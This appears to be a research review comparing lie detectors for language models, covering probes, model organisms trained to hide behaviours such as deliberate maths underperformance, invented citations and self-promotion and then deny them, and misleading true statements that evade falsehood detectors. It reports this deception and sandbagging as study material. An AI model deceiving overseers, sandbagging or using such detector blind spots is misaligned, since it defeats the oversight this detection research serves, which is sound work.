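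Reflexes also make a failed test hard to read. Suppose a detector ranks every real lie above every honest answer, but a fraction r of the test "lies" are reflexes that score just like honest answers. Its AUROC is then

1 − r/2.

If half of the labelled lies are reflexes, a perfect detector scores 0.75. A mediocre detector might get the same score on a test with perfect labels.

Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can show that a detector works on strategic lies without examples of such lies to test it on. They do not predict that detectors trained on simple lies will fail on strategic ones.

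### Model organisms with checked beliefs

Cooney and colleagues looked for evidence of belief in seven families of openly available model organisms and found little for most of them. For three families, the developers had checked only that the model misbehaved as intended. One of those teams wrote that its models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging", which means underperforming on purpose. Many organisms are fine-tunes of Llama 3.3 70B, which gives unreliable answers about its own behaviour. When asked about four behaviours it had never been trained to show, the ordinary version confessed to them on 17.5% to 20% of questions. Two newer Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%.

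The team therefore built its own organisms from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, which write out their reasoning before they answer. There are seven hidden behaviours:

- assuming that the user is a woman
- assuming that the user is a man
- getting maths questions wrong on purpose when they are in English
- inventing citations in answers about AI safety
- quietly promoting itself over other models
- praising the work of Anthropic researchers uncritically
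- steering users away from requests that could harm animals

One combination of behaviour and model did not produce consistent lies, which left 13 organisms. To make each one, the team wrote a system prompt that described the behaviour and told the model to deny it. GPT-5.5 lightly edited the model's responses to that prompt, and the team then fine-tuned the model on the edited responses without the system prompt.

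The organisms' reasoning often mentions the hidden behaviour just before they deny it. This is weaker evidence of belief than it seems, because the training data contained similar reasoning, which the model might only be repeating. So the team also tested the organisms on new tasks where the belief should matter but no one asks about it. The gender organisms assumed the intended gender in 60% of cases on Qwen 3.5 and 78% on Qwen 3.6. An earlier organism built to assume a female user assumed a male one 23% of the time. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions, including a hedge-fund interview puzzle that hid the maths in a story.

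Cooney and colleagues acknowledge a circularity in building test cases. Proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says amounts to detecting a lie, so researchers can only include lies that someone can detect by some method. A model that hid its belief even in its reasoning would fail this check and be left out of the test.

### From prompted lies to trained-in lies

For prompted lies, the team turned its trivia questions and 64 lie-inducing prompts into a test set called Varied Deception, with about 5,000 answers. Half of the prompts also tell the model to keep lying if the user challenges it. The team then tested three detectors that do not read the model's reasoning:

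- the probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, trained on instructed pairs
- a new "Did you lie?" probe, which reads the activations at the model's yes or no to that question, and whose training lies are all about which country a famous city is in
- a classifier that asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after the possible lie and uses the probabilities of the two answers

The table gives the medians:

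| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained-in | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

A language model that read the reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the organisms. This detector had an unfair advantage because the team had kept only lies whose reasoning revealed the belief.

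Part of the drop comes from the thresholds, which the team set on replies to everyday requests. The instructed-pair probe's balanced accuracy on trained-in lies was close to 0.5, the level expected from guessing, but the probe still ranked a lie above an honest answer three times out of four. The ranking also got worse, which changing the threshold can't fix.

The drop could be due to the fine-tuning or to the behaviour itself, since denying knowledge of a user's gender is unlike getting a trivia question wrong. To find out which, Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary Qwen 3.5 27B the system prompts they had used to make the gender organisms. The instructed-pair probe had an AUROC of only 0.68 and the unrelated questions 0.65 to 0.70, so these detectors fail on this behaviour even when a prompt produces it. The "Did you lie?" probe still worked, with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.93 and a balanced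 accuracy of 0.85, and the team concludes that fine-tuning caused this probe's failure on the gender organisms.

Another possible explanation is that the new probe did well on the prompted version by detecting obedience, and lost that cue when the team removed the prompt. The prompted model is obeying an order to deny when it answers questions about gender, but not when it answers the control questions about age or hair colour. Von Klinski and colleagues found that a probe trained on "Did you lie?" after instructed lies tends to classify obedience as lying. The control also covers only one behaviour in one model.

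These results don't show that mixed training fails on trained-in lies, because each detector learned from a narrow set of lies and Varied Deception was used only for testing. The team also tried training on more varied instructed pairs, which slightly lowered the median, but reports those results only for prompted lies.

### Training on many model organisms

Cooney and colleagues suggest training detectors on a diverse collection of model organisms. Nobody appears to have done this with a lie detector, but a similar experiment inspired the suggestion. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe their own hidden behaviours. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B into 682 models across eight categories, such as models that introduce errors only when asked to fix spelling. They then trained a single LoRA adapter that can be added to any of these models to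 make it describe its behaviour when asked a general question about itself.

The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours whose developers had trained them not to confess. An AI agent investigating these models identified the behaviour 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% with the next best tool. The adapter described the behaviour correctly at least once for 50 of the 56 models. So training on many model organisms can carry over to ones that other people made by other methods.

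Shenoy and colleagues report that the adapter improved with more diverse training data and with larger models, but the best overall results came from training on only six of the eight categories. Training that included models that underperform on purpose helped on a test of deliberate underperformance, as the patchwork view would predict.

The adapter also had trouble with a model trained to exploit the biases of a reward model, a system that scores answers during training. It revealed 16 of the model's 52 related habits but never the aim behind them, which was to get high scores. In strategic lies, the aim matters most. An adapter that reports behaviours isn't yet a lie detector, because a lie detector must also recognize when a model truthfully denies having a goal.

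Model organisms used to train lie detectors would need to vary in how they were trained, as well as in what they hide. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) argue in *How to train your model organism* that the training method affects which conclusions researchers can draw from an organism. In models with demographic biases in clinical reasoning, they found that preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another, kept the model closer to the original than ordinary fine-tuning on examples did. All 13 of Cooney and colleagues' organisms share one training recipe, so a detector trained on them could learn to detect traces of that recipe.

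A control used by Al Zami and colleagues would help here. They run the original model on the same transcript as the fine-tuned one. If a detector separates the lies only in the fine-tuned model's activations, it is responding to that model's state and not to the text. Honest denials from the fine-tuned model are still necessary, because its state may differ from the original's in ways unrelated to lying.

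### The FIBS probes on the same organisms

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their FIBS probes on the seven Qwen 3.6 organisms released by AISI and an eighth that they added. They asked each organism about its own hidden goal and about the goals of the others. An organism lies when it denies its own goal, but is honest when it denies another's. They removed the reasoning from the transcript, added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's scores for the two possible answers. They had trained the probes on FIBS transcripts run through the organism, not on the organism's own lies.

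The table gives results for the small-transformer probe. The baseline uses the organism's own answer to the added question, scored by how likely the organism was to admit the lie rather than deny it. Recall is measured at a threshold that flags at most 2% of that organism's honest answers.

| Organism | Probe AUROC | Own-answer AUROC | Probe recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird Labs | 0.997 | 0.99 | 94% |
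| Animal welfare | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% |
| Praise for Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% |
| Invented citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% |
| Self-promotion | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% |
| Assumes a male user | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% |
| Assumes a female user | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Wrong maths answers | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% |
| Median | 0.91 | 0.91 | 40% |

The probes had never been trained on lies from a model organism, so these are good results. But the organisms' own answers did just as well in the median, and much better on gender. An auditor could have produced similar rankings without FIBS or a probe, by asking the question and comparing two probabilities.

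Bird Labs, the eighth organism, is the most informative. When the system prompt marks the user as an enterprise customer, the model steers users who ask about graphics processors towards a fictional rental company and denies doing so. When the prompt marks the user as being on the free tier, the model behaves like the original. Changing one line of the prompt therefore determines whether the same denial is a lie. At the same threshold, the probe flagged 94% of the enterprise denials and 2% of the free ones. However, free-tier denials of the Bird Labs goal tended to score above denials of unrelated goals, with an AUROC of 0.745. A detector that responded only to lying would give about 0.5, so some of the probe's score comes from something else, perhaps the topic.

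The maths organism gave the worst result, and Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that it doesn't believe it has the hidden goal when it has no maths to do. When they put a maths question and the organism's wrong answer before the question about its goal, AUROC rose to 0.93. However, the transcript then contains an example of the misbehaviour, so a probe could detect the lie by comparing the denial with the earlier text. The explanation also fits poorly with the labels, because the team had kept only denials whose reasoning mentioned the hidden goal. If that reasoning is enough evidence of belief to label the denials as lies, it is odd to doubt the belief when the probe misses them. Smith and colleagues describe this difficulty, which arises because a missed lie and a wrong label look the same from outside.

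### Why the two sets of results differ

Much of the apparent conflict between near-chance balanced accuracy and AUROCs above 0.90 comes from the measures themselves. A probe that catches 40% of lies and correctly passes 98% of honest answers has a balanced accuracy of 0.69, not far above the 0.65 of the "Did you lie?" probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues also set the threshold on each organism's own honest answers, which an auditor would not normally have. A looser threshold would raise balanced accuracy but also cause more false alarms.

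A real difference remains in AUROC. For a closer comparison, Hollinsworth and colleagues scored their probes against honest answers to control questions, as Cooney and colleagues had done, this time with the reasoning left in the transcript:

| Probe | AuditBench behaviours | Gender | Maths | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| FIBS, small transformer | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
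| FIBS, linear probe on one layer | 0.72 to 0.80 | 0.81 to 0.92 | 0.60 to 0.79 | 0.74 to 0.86 |

The design of the probe explains a good part of the gap. With the same FIBS data, a linear probe on a single layer had a median between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on the layer. Training on 28 families of data rather than on lies about cities gave an advantage of about 0.11 at the best layer and none at the worst. The best layer was identified by its score on the test itself. Filtering does not explain the gap, because both teams kept only lies whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

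Even the 0.11 is not all due to variety, because the two studies also differ in the amount of training data, the questions used and the versions of Qwen. This comparison is the closest thing to a measurement of how much mixed training helps with trained-in lies, and it is consistent with anything from no benefit to a fairly useful one.

Both teams trained a new probe for each organism, so neither result shows whether one fixed probe would keep working after a developer fine-tuned the model again. Refitting can itself create differences between results. Jayabahu tested 14 wordings of a system prompt on a single model. Probes refitted to each wording had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on the deceptive trials, while one unchanged probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. The spread from 0.63 to 0.997 across organisms may therefore partly reflect variation introduced by refitting.

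### Hinted answers and censored topics

Hollinsworth and colleagues ran two more tests in which nobody told the model to lie. For the first, they started with multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten. They then added a hint, such as a note that the answer key marked D as correct, and kept the cases in which the model argued for D without mentioning the key. For comparison, they used the model's answers to the same questions when the hint matched its original choice. The probe scored the reply "Yes" to "Would you have given the same answer without the answer key?"

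In Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, the small-transformer probe and the models' own answers to the question both ranked these replies almost perfectly. With a threshold set on FIBS data, the probe flagged 53% to 97% of the lies and at most 7% of the honest replies in those models and the larger Nemotron and Kimi models.

This question avoids one of the problems with belief. A model might trust the answer key and sincerely change its mind, but its answer would still be false if it said it would have answered the same way without the key. The results also suggest that larger models can tell when a hint changed their answer, whereas Hopkins and colleagues suggested that their detectors missed unfaithful reasoning because the model lacked that information. Their hint, however, was a pattern in earlier examples, which may be harder to notice than a sentence about an answer key.

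This is less clearly a new kind of lie for the probes, because one FIBS family includes unfaithful reasoning. The experimenters also wrote the "Yes", so the probe scored a lie that the model had not generated.

The test on censored topics used 90 politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China often make false statements. These falsehoods come from the developers' training rather than from an experimenter's prompt or fine-tuning. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers, and the team used only those graded clearly deceptive or fully truthful. All four FIBS designs had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on Kimi K3 and on every Qwen model except the smallest. On Kimi K3, two of the designs flagged every deceptive answer and no truthful ones.

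These scores probably overstate how well the probes would work in use. The team excluded answers in the middle of the grading scale, which made up 81% to 92% of each model's answers. The honest answers for each model came from only 2 to 22 of the 90 questions, so a probe could score well by recognizing the topics on which the model tends to be honest. The grades also record only whether another model rated an answer false, so they don't distinguish lies from mistakes.

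### How close these lies come to strategic ones

Like strategic lies, the lies about hints occur without an instruction to deceive, but they serve no obvious goal. The censored answers may be automatic responses learned in training, like refusals of certain requests.

The animal-welfare organism probably comes closest. The prompt behind its training data gave it a reason to lie, because users who learned of its agenda would stop using it and it could then do less for animals. The FIBS probe reached an AUROC of 0.94 on its denials and detected half of them at the strict threshold. Most of the other organisms learned to reason that their policy was to deny, which is closer to following a rule.

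Still, Cooney and colleagues trained every organism to lie using transcripts of a model that was following a prompt, and they warn that the lies may still resemble prompted ones. A goal that a model developed on its own during training might leave different traces. They also didn't train any of the organisms to evade a detector. The results make it more plausible that detectors trained on prompted and scripted lies can catch strategic ones, but the experiments didn't test this.

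Bird Labs also points out that a model with a harmful goal only in some contexts may sincerely deny the goal in all the others. An auditor who asks in one of those other contexts would then get an honest denial, which even a perfect lie detector would not flag.

### Deception without false statements

Smith and colleagues suggest that a detector of known falsehoods could catch every case of strategic deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* disputes this, because a model can deceive with true statements, as Mr. Bronston did about his Swiss bank accounts. The paper tests this with 97 questions, each with an honest reply, a lie and a misleading reply that is not false. For example, a model asked what a hippopotamus eats could mislead by saying that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey such as antelope and zebras. After seeing two examples of such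 replies, Gemma 2 9B chose the misleading reply for 74 of the 97 questions.

Probes trained on true and false statements caught far fewer of the misleading replies than of the lies. Adding a question before each training statement, so that it became part of a dialogue, narrowed the gap:

| Model and training | Lies flagged | Misleading truths flagged | Honest replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, statements | 84% | 54% | 23% |
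| Llama 3.1 8B, dialogue | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, statements | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma 2 9B, dialogue | 80% | 64% | 5% |

The models are small and the replies come from a fixed list, so the percentages may not carry over to larger models that write their own replies. But the limit does not depend on these percentages. Hollinsworth and colleagues leave misleading truths out of their definition of a knowing falsehood, so even a perfect detector of such falsehoods would not flag Mr. Bronston's answer. Adding more kinds of lie to the training data would only make the detector better at finding knowing falsehoods.

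Follow-up questions can catch some of these cases. Smith and colleagues propose questioning a model after each test and running the falsehood detector on its replies, which could force it to either admit the deception or tell an outright lie. The wording would matter a great deal. Mr. Bronston could have honestly answered yes to "Did you respond truthfully?" without revealing his account, but "Have you ever had a personal account in a Swiss bank?" would have forced him to admit it or lie. An examiner has to suspect the account before asking that question.
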